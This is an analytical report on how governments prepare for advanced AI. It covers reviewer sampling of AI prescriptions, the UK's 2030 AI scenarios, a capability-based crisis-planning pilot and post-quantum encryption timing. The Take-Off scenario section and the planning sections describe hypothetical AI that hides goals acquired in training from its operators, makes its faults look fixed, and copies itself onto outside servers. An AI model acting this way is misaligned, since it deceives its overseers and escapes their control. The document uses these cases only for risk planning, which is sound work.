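Reviewing gets harder as the software improves, because someone who approves page after page of correct work tends to stop reading closely. If one prescription in 200 contains a real error, a physician who samples 100 a month will come across one every two months on average. Airport baggage screeners have the same problem, so many airports insert fake images of weapons into the scans to see whether staff notice them. Utah could have companies mix a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into each month's sample, stop them before they reach a pharmacy, and publish how many the reviewers caught. This would also provide an estimate of the share of errors that reviewers notice, which the rule of three leaves out.

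Today's reviewers learned to treat acne by treating it, and many still see patients elsewhere, so their skill is unlikely to fade within a one-year pilot. The training of their successors is a bigger worry. Fadul argues that dermatologists should spend less time on basic acne and more on melanoma, which is a good use of scarce specialists. But if that happens everywhere, young doctors will see few ordinary cases and be less able to recognize unusual ones. The ministry's junior analysts would lose practice on routine forecasts in the same way. A hospital or a ministry could reserve a share of ordinary cases for trainees to work through before they see the software's answer, though those cases will cost more.

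The emergency plan also requires enough physicians to carry it out. If Nolla were issuing 10,000 prescriptions a month in stage 3, physicians would be reviewing about 1,000 of them. After one severe event, they would immediately have to review all 10,000, and the company would have had no commercial reason to keep ten times as many physicians available. New acne patients could wait a few weeks, but patients who need their blood-pressure pills renewed can't. A state that moves renewals to the last stage should therefore first make the company show which physicians would take over, and how quickly.

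## The UK government's five scenarios for 2030

Utah can learn about its prescribing software from a few hundred reviewed cases, but no government can run a pilot to find out how AI will have developed by 2030. The UK government has therefore described five possibilities, so that departments can test their plans against all of them. GO-Science, the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, published the current set in June 2026 and hopes departments will use it as a shared baseline for long-term planning. Working through the scenarios is a good way to find weak assumptions in a plan, but much less useful for deciding how much to spend.

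### How GO-Science built the scenarios

Officials wrote the first set of scenarios quickly in 2023 to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains the method, which combined workshops with morphological analysis, a technique for working out which outcomes could plausibly occur together. More than 70 experts contributed.

The team listed 27 factors that were important and highly uncertain, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each uncertainty, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. The high extreme for capability, for example, is an early form of artificial general intelligence that could set its own goals and improve itself.

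Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed incoherent ones by checking each outcome against those of the other uncertainties, 40 pairs in all. Ruling out a pair removes every combination that contains it, which is 2³ = 8 because the other three uncertainties can each turn out either way. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted to choose the five they found most diverse and informative.

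For the 2026 edition, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, making six uncertainties, because a country can use AI widely without many people losing their jobs. GO-Science also moved shortages of chips and data under capability and rewrote all the evidence and stories. The ends of the five-point scales used to score each scenario now mark the plausible range for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI that is substantially better than in mid-2026. The five scenarios cover only five of the 15,625 possible combinations of scores on the six scales.

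### What AI can do in each scenario

AI progress slows in the first two scenarios, continues in the next two and accelerates sharply in the last. A higher security score means safer AI, and a higher displacement score means AI replaces more workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
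| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts where a computer can check the answer. On other well-defined tasks it is about as good as a competent human assistant. Skilled people are still better at setting goals, negotiating and making sensitive judgements. The scenarios differ in how people use these abilities. In Slow Burn, legal liability, public opposition and unreliable software keep organisations from giving AI much autonomy, and the jobs that disappear are mainly the most junior ones. In Open Frontier, cheap models that anyone can download spread faster. Finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, and criminals use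 the same models for cyberattacks.

In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, people still direct and review most of the work, partly because computing power is scarce. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many remote jobs from 2029, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Senior staff approve the main decisions but override the AI less and less often.

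Take-Off is the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would make it better than people at analysis in nearly every institution. People still sign off on important decisions, but they struggle to understand the AI's recommendations and almost always approve them. The leading AI system has also picked up goals during training that it hides from its operators.

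AI could surpass the finance ministry at part of its analytical work long before Take-Off. In all five scenarios, AI does best on tasks where someone can check the answer, as officials can with a revenue forecast.

Parts of the slow scenarios are already out of date. GO-Science describes AI that in 2030 can do software tasks lasting days but still has trouble producing novel insights. By November 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of about a working week, and OpenAI had published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. GO-Science could reply that mathematics is easy to check, but a department that uses Slow Burn as its cautious case should first update it with what AI can do now.

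AI may also reach the middle trajectory's month-long tasks early. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings from 40 hours. AI would reach that length in mid-2027 at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or in early 2028 at the older rate of one every seven months. METR's figures cover only software tasks, whereas GO-Science describes AI that people trust with most office work, so the rest of the trajectory could take much longer.

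### Training analysts in all five scenarios

GO-Science recommends asking how a plan would fare in each scenario, where it would fail, and what officials should start, stop or change today. Some government analysts have begun to ask similar questions about their own jobs. In the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the head of a Cabinet Office foresight team suggests three scenarios for analysts over five years.

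Suppose the finance ministry plans to recruit 80 trainees a year instead of 100, teach them to test AI systems, and buy its software from one American supplier. Trainees who start in 2026 will qualify in 2032, two years after the scenarios end, so officials have to imagine how each scenario would continue until then.

The plan mostly works in the Slow Burn scenario. Analysts spend less time on routine work and more on framing problems and validating results, as the ministry has trained them to do. The supplier is the weak point, because a market correction in 2028 causes many start-ups to collapse. The ministry therefore needs a contract that lets it move its work to another supplier.

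In Open Frontier, the ministry could run a capable open model on its own computers instead of depending on the supplier. But anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model, and attacks generally outpace defences, so the trainees would have to learn to spot tampered models and data. The ministry could also hire people with some experience whom private firms had laid off, so it would have less need to train its own analysts.

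In Augmented Growth, the most comfortable scenario for most workers, many people depend so heavily on AI that their skills fade and they struggle when it fails. The training has a gap here, because trainees would need regular practice without AI. Pay is also rising quickly in jobs that use AI, so the ministry might train 80 analysts a year and lose many of them to private firms.

In Transformation Economy, a ministry would still have reason to recruit, even though AI can do most of what a remote worker does. Entry-level hiring collapses, but demand for experienced experts holds up, and employers run short of them as they leave the workforce. A ministry that had kept recruiting would have analysts that other employers lacked. It would need them because income tax receipts are falling, welfare costs are rising, and revenue models based on the old economy would probably stop working. The same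 fiscal pressure would make the training budget an obvious target for cuts. Two American companies supply the leading systems, and access can depend on diplomatic relations.

The plan fails in the Take-Off scenario because analysts can add little to the AI's work, and a course in testing software would protect poorly against a system that hides its aims and makes its faults look fixed. The ministry could keep simple revenue models that its staff understand and refuse to base its largest decisions on the AI alone, but no training plan would solve the wider problem.

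A contract the ministry can leave would help in Slow Burn, Open Frontier and Transformation Economy. Having analysts practise working without AI would help in any scenario where they might have to do without it or challenge it. Officials could adopt both measures now at modest cost. The exercise alone isn't enough to decide whether to recruit 80 trainees or 50, because officials would also have to estimate the costs in each scenario, as in the earlier regret table.

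Officials can also look for signs of which scenario is emerging. On the figures GO-Science uses, open models matched the best closed ones after about three months, but in the Transformation Economy scenario they are around 18 months behind. If the gap widened towards a year, the ministry would have good reason to secure a second supplier quickly. Another sign is the share of UK firms using AI, which is about one in four in 2026 and around half in the Augmented Growth scenario.

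In the table, every scenario with highly capable AI also has high adoption, although GO-Science acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could keep adoption of capable AI low. The omission matters a great deal to the ministry because software might analyse spending better than the ministry's staff while officials were unable or unwilling to rely on it. Several famous forecasts failed because AI did well on tests but replaced workers much later than predicted. If that happened again, the ministry might need all 100 trainees.

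### How quickly scenarios go out of date

The first set of scenarios covered the years to 2030, but officials replaced it in June 2026. They had dated it January 2024 but didn't publish it until April 2025, more than a year later.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) warned that some parts of its scenarios might soon become dated. At the low end of its capability scale, AI in 2030 would still be limited to "call and response" with human oversight, but by early 2026, models could complete software tasks lasting several hours on their own. GO-Science has since changed the AI Disappoints scenario to Slow Burn because it now considers AI unlikely to conclusively disappoint.

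Views about which outcomes belong together also changed. No scenario in the 2023 set combined very unsafe AI with wide use. The least safe scenario scored 2 for use, and the most widely used scored 4 for safety. Experts had thought wide use fit best with safe systems, since people avoid technology they distrust. The 2026 edition merged those two scenarios into Take-Off, which scores 1 for security and 4 for adoption because governments and companies are racing each other and dismissing the warnings. This is a reason to be cautious about the step that reduced 32 combinations to 13, since experts can have sensible reasons for finding a combination unlikely and still miss the pressures that could produce it.

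The critical uncertainties barely changed. A department can probably use the same questions for years, but it should update the answers at least annually. It should start with the slowest scenario, because AI progress makes that one obsolete first.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also contains five scenarios, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and whether one developer dominates. The Centre started with 25 factors, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations before any are eliminated. It cites the UK scenarios in support of its method, so the resemblance between the two sets does not independently confirm either.

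The UK government's scenarios give more specific dates, which makes them easier to check but means they go out of date sooner. In the Plateau scenario, progress levels off by late 2026 as developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. AI actually improved rapidly that year, although a plateau could still come later.

### Leaving out probabilities and UK policy

GO-Science treats the likelihood of each scenario as outside its scope. It considers the uncertainty too deep for more data or calculation to resolve. The scenarios also overlap, and the future may combine them or move from one to another, so assigning them probabilities that add up to 100% would make little sense.

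The scenarios have no official probabilities, so readers supply their own. GO-Science presents a case study in which the Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. The department reasoned that the important question for health and care was how the UK would use advanced AI, not whether it would exist. Its assumption was a forecast about the first critical uncertainty, and progress in 2026 makes it reasonable. But leaving out the other scenarios meant the exercise could not show which of the department's plans would waste money if progress slowed.

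Readers may also wrongly treat the number of scenarios with a given outcome as a rough guide to how likely that outcome is. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered these futures plausible but thought misuse more relevant to policymakers. Someone who counted its scenarios would conclude that powerful open models always lead to large-scale misuse.

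Estimating rough odds for the three trajectories would be a better compromise, because they overlap much less than the five scenarios. Even a range as wide as 10 to 40 percent for the fastest trajectory would help a department see whether its decision depends on the exact figure.

The case for leaving out UK policy is stronger. If a scenario already included a national retraining programme, officials could not use it to test whether they needed one. But the government in these stories does nothing as unemployment reaches recession levels, which the Government Office for Science called implausible in the first edition. Departments also can't see how their responses would interact. Hiring laid-off analysts might work for one ministry in Open Frontier but not for ten ministries competing for the same people.

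The Centre for Future Generations includes government responses in its scenarios. In one ending, a research group breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model, hackers use the uncensored versions, and the US, the EU and China pass laws against publishing such models. Including these responses gives a fuller picture of how a crisis might unfold, but a policymaker can't use that ending to find out what would happen without the laws.

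The UK scenarios do not fully follow their own rule. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries, which include the UK, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI, so one of the most favourable conditions in the set depends on UK diplomacy. A department should treat that agreement as something the government would have to achieve, and also test its plan without it.

### Whether vivid stories distort judgement

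*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, warns that scenarios can worsen the judgements they are supposed to improve. People who read about a possible future tend to think it more likely, and a frightening story can make them ignore probability altogether. Planners may also focus on one scenario even when they have several.

Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario contains six independent claims, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all six are right is 0.6⁶, or less than 5 percent. The claims in Take-Off are linked, which raises the figure, but the whole story can never be more likely than its least likely part. Yet a reader may find Take-Off more believable because it includes a leaked memo about an AI trying to copy itself to an outside server.

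Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one encouraged planners to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental war more likely. Similarly, a finance ministry that planned only for Take-Off might stop training analysts and then lack them if one of the other four scenarios happened.

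Montgomery and Nelson's paper is mainly about fictional security scenarios, and they do not want planners to stop using them. People already have stories about the future in mind, many of them from films, and Montgomery and Nelson think it better to examine scenarios deliberately than to be guided by those stories without noticing. They recommend commissioning a diverse set of scenarios and involving experts, as the UK government did. They also cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients, a finding that was useful however unlikely the attack was.

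Their advice to avoid heroic assumptions about technology is harder to apply to AI. They would exclude scenarios that depend on machine-learning methods not yet invented. But in 2020, this rule would have excluded scenarios with the reasoning models responsible for much of the progress since 2024.

Officials could instead write down how likely they think each of the three trajectories is, before and after reading the stories. If an official read only the stories and their estimate for the fastest trajectory rose from 10 to 30 percent, the vivid writing would be the likely cause, since the stories contain no new evidence.

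### Whether departments have changed any decisions

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in her foreword that departments have used the scenarios to stress-test policies. Thirteen government bodies, including the Treasury, joined workshops for the 2026 edition. This is evidence that government bodies are interested in the scenarios, but not that they changed any plans because of them.

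The health department's work is the only detailed example. Its officials adapted three scenarios and interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others. They then analysed the transcripts for common themes and used the results to improve the scenarios. GO-Science reports no budget, rule or programme that the department changed as a result.

Departments don't always publish their reasons for changing an internal plan, so the scenarios may have had effects that nobody has reported. A department could easily check by recording its plan and budget before the exercise and again six months later, and noting the reason for each change. The Treasury could then judge whether the exercise was worth the officials' time.

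The first edition was also more direct about what to do. The Government Office for Science named three "low regret" areas: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration. The 2026 edition presents its main findings as an aid to interpretation and avoids prescribing policy. In December 2026, the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* pressed Andy Burnham's government to prepare for the risks. To do that, departments would have to turn the scenarios into a list of things to build, each with a cost and a deadline.

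## Choosing which government capabilities to build: a 2026 pilot

A department can use capability-based planning to turn scenarios into a list of things to build. Planners ask what a government would have to be able to do in many different crises, so they don't need to agree on which crisis is most likely. The approach aims to prevent failures like the UK's pandemic planning, which focused on the most likely pandemic and left the country badly prepared for COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of the approach for AI. The pilot is too small to show what a government should build first, but the method can find gaps that the UK's official risk assessment tends to miss.

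### How the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic

Influenza ranked first in the UK's official risk assessments from 2005 and in the public risk register from 2008 to 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* explains that officials planned around two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while any other new disease would kill about 200. Officials had based the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which stayed small. Nobody planned for a new coronavirus that spread as widely as influenza, although SARS and a related disease, MERS, had made one foreseeable.

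The ranking was defensible. The twentieth century had three influenza pandemics, so officials put the chance of another at 3 percent a year, and the Inquiry still considers influenza the greatest pandemic risk. But officials wrongly let one scenario stand for all pandemics. They also assumed that mass illness was inevitable and planned to cope with it rather than prevent it. As a result, they gave too little thought to large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation, which would have been useful against many diseases.

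Katharine Hammond directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which produced the assessments. She told the Inquiry that the office did not have the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Anyone who proposes that officials consider more futures has to answer this objection. The Inquiry agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment in 2021, that officials should set priorities by impact and preparedness, because likelihood is often hard to estimate with confidence.

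### Why the risk register misses some AI crises

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. According to an official document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), an event had to be a credible possibility within two years to be included in the assessment. In general, this meant either a chance of at least 1 in 100,000 in the next year or credible evidence that attackers had the intent and ability to carry it out.

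Sam Hilton, a Cambridge researcher, criticises both limits in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to a House of Lords committee. Officials cut the horizon from five years to two in 2019, which left out risks from new technologies that are unlikely now but may become likely later. The probability floor also depends on somebody being able to estimate the probability reasonably well. When a risk is highly uncertain, officials end up excluding it based on a guess.

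Mengesha and colleagues cite the same two limits as reasons the assessment misses AI risks, but the current rules are looser than they suggest. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards and two years ahead for malicious attacks. The length of the horizon can determine whether a response is ready in time. If a crisis will happen in 2032 and the government needs four years to prepare, a five-year horizon brings the crisis into the assessment in 2027 and the response is ready in 2031, whereas a two-year horizon delays both by three years, so the response isn't ready until 2034.

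The floor of a 1 in 100,000 chance may not exclude much either. Several published forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe well above that, though officials would have to be willing to use them. A bigger obstacle is that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy or security, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. Officials do have to record how AI worsens emergencies such as cyberattacks, but a crisis that begins with an AI system doesn't fit well into either category.

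The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. If criminals used AI to black out a city, the government's existing plans for power cuts would still help. Those plans would be much less useful if a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) copied itself onto rented computers. Officials would need to know who would notice, which agency was in charge, and whether anyone had the legal power to make the computing company switch the machines off.

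### From scenarios to a rated list

Mengesha and colleagues, who work in the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, start with questions like these. Their method comes from military planning. Sharon Caudle describes how the US Department of Homeland Security began borrowing it from the Defense Department in 2004. A government capability is something a government can do in response to events, as distinct from what an AI system can do.

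The team first chose four classes of threat and described each with three yes-or-no questions.

| Threat class | First question | Second question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Is the harm tangible? | Has the AI improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the use authorised? | Does the AI act without human approval? |
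| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? | Is the use authorised? | Do only a few actors have the AI? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? | Do only a few actors have the AI? | Does the AI act without human approval? |

The three questions give eight combinations of answers per class, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one, choosing the most severe if several fitted. Four classes should produce 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations probably still have no scenario.

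Next, the team listed 65 capabilities, each consisting of a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI system that is already in use. Raters then judge each capability in each scenario on five points:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable:** a competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation.
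- **Necessary:** the response fails without it, because there is no realistic substitute.
- **Effectiveness:** from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis).
- **Side effects:** from 1 (only money and staff time) to 3 (harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger).

The first three are yes-or-no checks. If a capability isn't applicable, the raters leave the rest blank. Otherwise they write down their reasons before giving scores. They imagine the government using the capability as soon as three conditions are met: the need exists, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the action could reach its target. They also assume that any earlier step the capability relies on is missing and that later steps work. Someone rating a computing cut-off would therefore assume that no tracking system exists to find the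 rogue model, but that other officials can restore services afterwards.

Decision rules turn the ratings into priorities without requiring probabilities. The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, at least partly effective, and free of severe side effects. The insurance rule counts the scenarios in which the crisis is a global catastrophe or worse and the capability is both necessary and at least partly effective. A stricter worst-case rule counts only crises that threaten human existence.

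"No-regret" has a narrower meaning here than in the finance ministry's decision table, where regret included the cost of each option. This scale leaves out cost, so a capability that costs £10 million and one that costs £10 billion can both score 1 for side effects. A treasury would have to add prices before using the ranking to write a budget.

### A small example with invented ratings

Suppose a government compares three capabilities in four scenarios. In each cell, the first number is effectiveness and the second is side effects. "N" marks a capability that nothing else could replace, and a dash means the capability isn't applicable. The number beside each scenario is its severity, which is 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to human existence.

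| Capability | Payments fault (1) | Cyberattack (2) | Outbreak (2) | Escaped AI (3) | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis team | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1, N | 2, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Backup payment system | 3, 1, N | 2, 1 | – | 2, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Computing cut-off | 2, 3 | 2, 2, N | – | 3, 2, N | 2 | 2 |

Under the no-regret rule, the crisis team comes first because it helps a little in every scenario. The cut-off comes last, partly because using it during the payments fault would severely harm everyone else who relies on the same computers. Under the insurance rule, the cut-off comes first because nothing else could do its job in the cyberattack or against the escaped AI. The crisis team ranks above the backup system under both rules, so officials who disagreed about which rule to use could still agree on that part of the order.

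The two rules could also agree on the top priority if one judgement changed. If the raters decided that nothing could replace the crisis team in the cyberattack or against the escaped AI, the team's insurance score would rise from 1 to 3, and it would come first under both rules.

### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities. With 28 scenarios, they filled in about a fifth of the full table's 1,820 cells. They assigned the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and they aren't very confident in the resulting order.

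Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counts only scenarios where a capability changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects. Mobilising institutions met that standard in just 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off deployed AI systems did best, at 32 percent. The two forms of coordination help in more crises than cutting off AI systems does, but they seldom decide the outcome.

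The team suggests that if the order stays this stable in a full study, a government could act before settling how much risk it will accept. But the stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the rules overlap, and rules that count many of the same cases will often produce similar rankings. For example, every case that passes the do-no-harm rule, which allows only the lowest level of side effects, also passes the no-regret rule. The order changed most under the rule that demanded greater effectiveness, so officials still need to decide whether they want help in many crises or a decisive response to a few.

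A competent government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in most of the scenarios that called for it. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was largest for loss of control, at 62 percent, and for concentration of power, at 57 percent. It was 38 percent for biology and 36 percent for cyberattacks, where governments already have outbreak teams and cybersecurity agencies. These figures describe a hypothetical competent government, and the team has not checked what the UK or any other country can actually do.

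Loss-of-control scenarios required the most capabilities, up to 12 of the 13 at once. Small failure rates compound, as in the 50-step loan assessment. If each of the 12 capabilities worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the response would succeed only 28 percent of the time.

This result also shows a problem with building capabilities one at a time from the top of a ranking. If a response needs twelve capabilities, a government with eleven may be no better off than one with none. Officials should also check which scenarios they could handle completely after adding one or two capabilities. In the pilot, the scenarios that needed the fewest capabilities tended to need coordination, which is a better reason to start with coordination than the ranking alone.

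Governments can also improve coordination cheaply. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators already work. They cite a Chatham House study that found governments were still building such networks during the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, when they already needed them.

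The lead institution should probably be the Cabinet Office, because an escaped AI could involve the technology department, the Home Office, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury at once, and the Cabinet Office can coordinate them all. The UK normally makes one department responsible for each risk, but the Inquiry wants to abolish this system for emergencies that affect the whole country. An official review in 2022 had found that the system can stall in new kinds of crisis, because departments are sometimes reluctant to take responsibility.

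### The American and British precedents

The United States built a national list of this kind two decades ago. The Department of Homeland Security wrote fifteen planning scenarios, identified the tasks they involved, and derived its Target Capabilities List from those tasks. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism. GAO's *Homeland Security*, a 2005 review by Congress's auditors, found that the 36 capabilities then on the list emphasised terrorism but could apply to all hazards. An explosion at a chemical plant, for instance, calls for much the same rescue teams whether it was an accident or an attack. A list derived from skewed scenarios can therefore be useful, but it is likely to omit capabilities that only the neglected hazards require.

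The list was also slow to change. Mengesha and colleagues complain that scenarios from the mid-2000s continued to shape American planning long after the threats had changed. The government later replaced the list with a set of "core capabilities", but the *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* matches each of the 37 capabilities on the 2007 list to one in the new set. This continuity fits the complaint, although much of the old list may have been worth keeping. AI scenarios would need revising much more often, as the UK's set has shown.

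The UK already has a process that could use AI scenarios. Its National Capabilities Assessment examines how well prepared the government is in 23 areas of emergency response. In 2026, a dedicated team challenged the findings for the first time, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell how large the gaps in preparedness are or whether the government has closed any.

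It also tests preparedness against reasonable worst-case scenarios, the same kind that misled pandemic planners. If none of them involves losing control of an AI system, the assessment won't show whether anyone could shut one down. The government is reviewing its risk methods, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plans to start applying the lessons in 2027. That would be a good time to add AI scenarios, but someone would have to lead the work, and Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for deriving AI capabilities across departments.

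### Whether the method replaces one guess with another

Capability-based planning avoids estimating how likely each crisis is, but whoever chooses the scenarios still influences the result. If every scenario counts equally, adding scenarios of one type gives that type more weight. In the invented example, adding two more outbreaks much like the first would raise the crisis team's insurance score from 1 to 3, putting it ahead of the computing cut-off without anyone changing a rating.

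Mengesha and colleagues accept this, but argue that fixed questions make the bias visible and stop planners from filling the list with whatever worries them most. This improves on the American scenarios but doesn't remove the bias, because someone still chose the four threat classes and the questions. The preference for severe versions also pushes the set towards extreme futures. Every scenario fits at least two of the UK government's five worlds for 2030, but few fit the slowest one. Officials could rerun the ranking without each threat class in turn, and treat a capability as a safe choice only if it stays near the top each time.

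The ratings are a weaker point because no government has ever had to contain an escaped frontier model, so there is no record of how well a computing cut-off would work. With 28 scenarios, changing the rating in one moves a capability's share by 3.6 percentage points, so small differences in the ranking mean little. More raters would reduce the effect of individual quirks, but not of mistakes that experts share.

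Adding raters would also take many more hours of work, so Hammond's objection about capacity applies again. If three experts each rated all 1,820 cells and spent ten minutes on each, they would need 910 hours in total. A government could manage this, but only if suitable experts can spare the time. The team has tried using language models to turn written assessments into scores, and says models would need validation against expert judgement before they could take over more of the rating. Officials should be especially careful about letting AI rate the measures for shutting AI down.

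Equal weights also share the weakness of minimax regret, since they treat a remote scenario and a fairly likely one alike. Officials could rerun the ranking with several sets of probabilities that informed people hold, and see whether the same capabilities still rank highest.

The pilot leaves out slow change almost entirely. The team preferred crises with clear triggers or tangible harms, because these make it easier to say when a government should act. If AI gradually takes over an institution's expert work, there may be no clear moment to act. Over ten years of sensible-looking staffing decisions, the finance ministry could lose its ability to check a revenue forecast, even though none of those decisions would count as an emergency.

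This omission also affects the results for sudden crises. The "deployable" gate assumes a competent government that can improvise with the people it has. If the ministry had let most of its analysts go and its AI supplier then had to shut down, officials could not quickly assemble a team to forecast revenue by hand. Some capabilities that look easy to improvise in 2026 may therefore need deliberate preparation by 2032.

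The ministry could adapt the method to its own problem, which develops more slowly. It might list functions such as checking, replacing and explaining, apply them to targets such as the revenue model or a loan assessment, and rate them in scenarios that unfold over years. It could ask each year, rather than at a moment of crisis, whether its staff could still do the job within a month if they had to. It would use a timed exercise to find out, which would give better evidence than most of the ratings in the pilot.

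Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave timing out of both versions, so a government could have a sound list of capabilities and still start building them too late.

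## When preparation must start: the switch to new encryption

When a government should start building a capability depends on its lead time, the time between deciding to build it and being able to use it. The finance ministry's analysts have a lead time of six years, and a new regulator also takes years to set up. Replacing the encryption that protects the internet takes much longer, so governments began before anyone had built the quantum computers they were worried about. In 2026 this head start proved useful against AI, a threat the planners did not have in mind.

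### Why governments began early

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over an open line. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it. The protection depends on a calculation that is easy in one direction and extremely slow in the other. For example, multiplying two large primes takes a moment, but factoring the product to recover them can be beyond any existing computer. RSA, a widely used method, depends on factoring, and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, depends on a related problem.

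The same mathematics produces digital signatures, which show that a payment instruction or software update came from the right sender. Cryptography also protects everyday things such as bank logins, private calls and Wi-Fi networks (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly. Nobody has built one that large, and doing so may take years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nevertheless asked cryptographers for replacement methods in 2016 and published its first three standards in 2024. These "post-quantum" methods run on ordinary computers but depend on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, even with a quantum computer.

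The switch is slow because encryption is in so many places. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) covers network protocols, software libraries, hardware, the systems that issue digital certificates, and applications. Engineers often have to change these in order, since an application can't use a method that its library lacks. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve methods, meaning it will discourage their use, after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that NIST will disallow them after 2035. That date is 19 years after NIST first asked for replacements.

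### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple rule for when to begin. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years the migration will take, and z the years until an attack becomes possible. An organisation is already late if

x + y > z

Suppose the finance ministry has negotiating papers on public loans that must stay secret for 10 years. It needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and an attack on the old encryption will become possible in 15. Since 10 + 7 = 17, the ministry is starting two years too late. A message it sends on the last day of the old encryption, in year 7, must stay secret until year 17, but an attacker can read it from year 15. The same problem affects everything the ministry sends with the old encryption after year 5.

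The attacker can record the encrypted traffic now and decrypt it in year 15. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already doing this. If nobody could record the traffic, the ministry wouldn't have to count the ten years of secrecy and could wait eight years before starting.

Most digital signatures are in that easier position, because a forger has to break one while people still rely on it. This is a good reason to replace encryption first. The US government has set its agencies milestones of 2030 for the methods that establish secret keys and 2031 for signatures.

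Nobody knows the value of z, of course. Suppose two advisers give the ministry these probabilities:

| When an attack becomes possible | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Before year 12 | 5% | 5% |
| Years 12 to 17 | 20% | 20% |
| Years 17 to 30 | 60% | 15% |
| After year 30, or never | 15% | 60% |

Both advisers give a 25 percent chance that an attack comes before year 17, although the first expects one within 30 years and the second thinks there will probably not be one. The ministry needs only that shared estimate to decide whether it can delay, because a migration that starts today protects all its new messages from any attack after year 17, whether it comes in year 18 or year 80. If the ministry will accept at most a 5 percent chance of exposing its loan papers, it is already late by either adviser's estimate and should start now.

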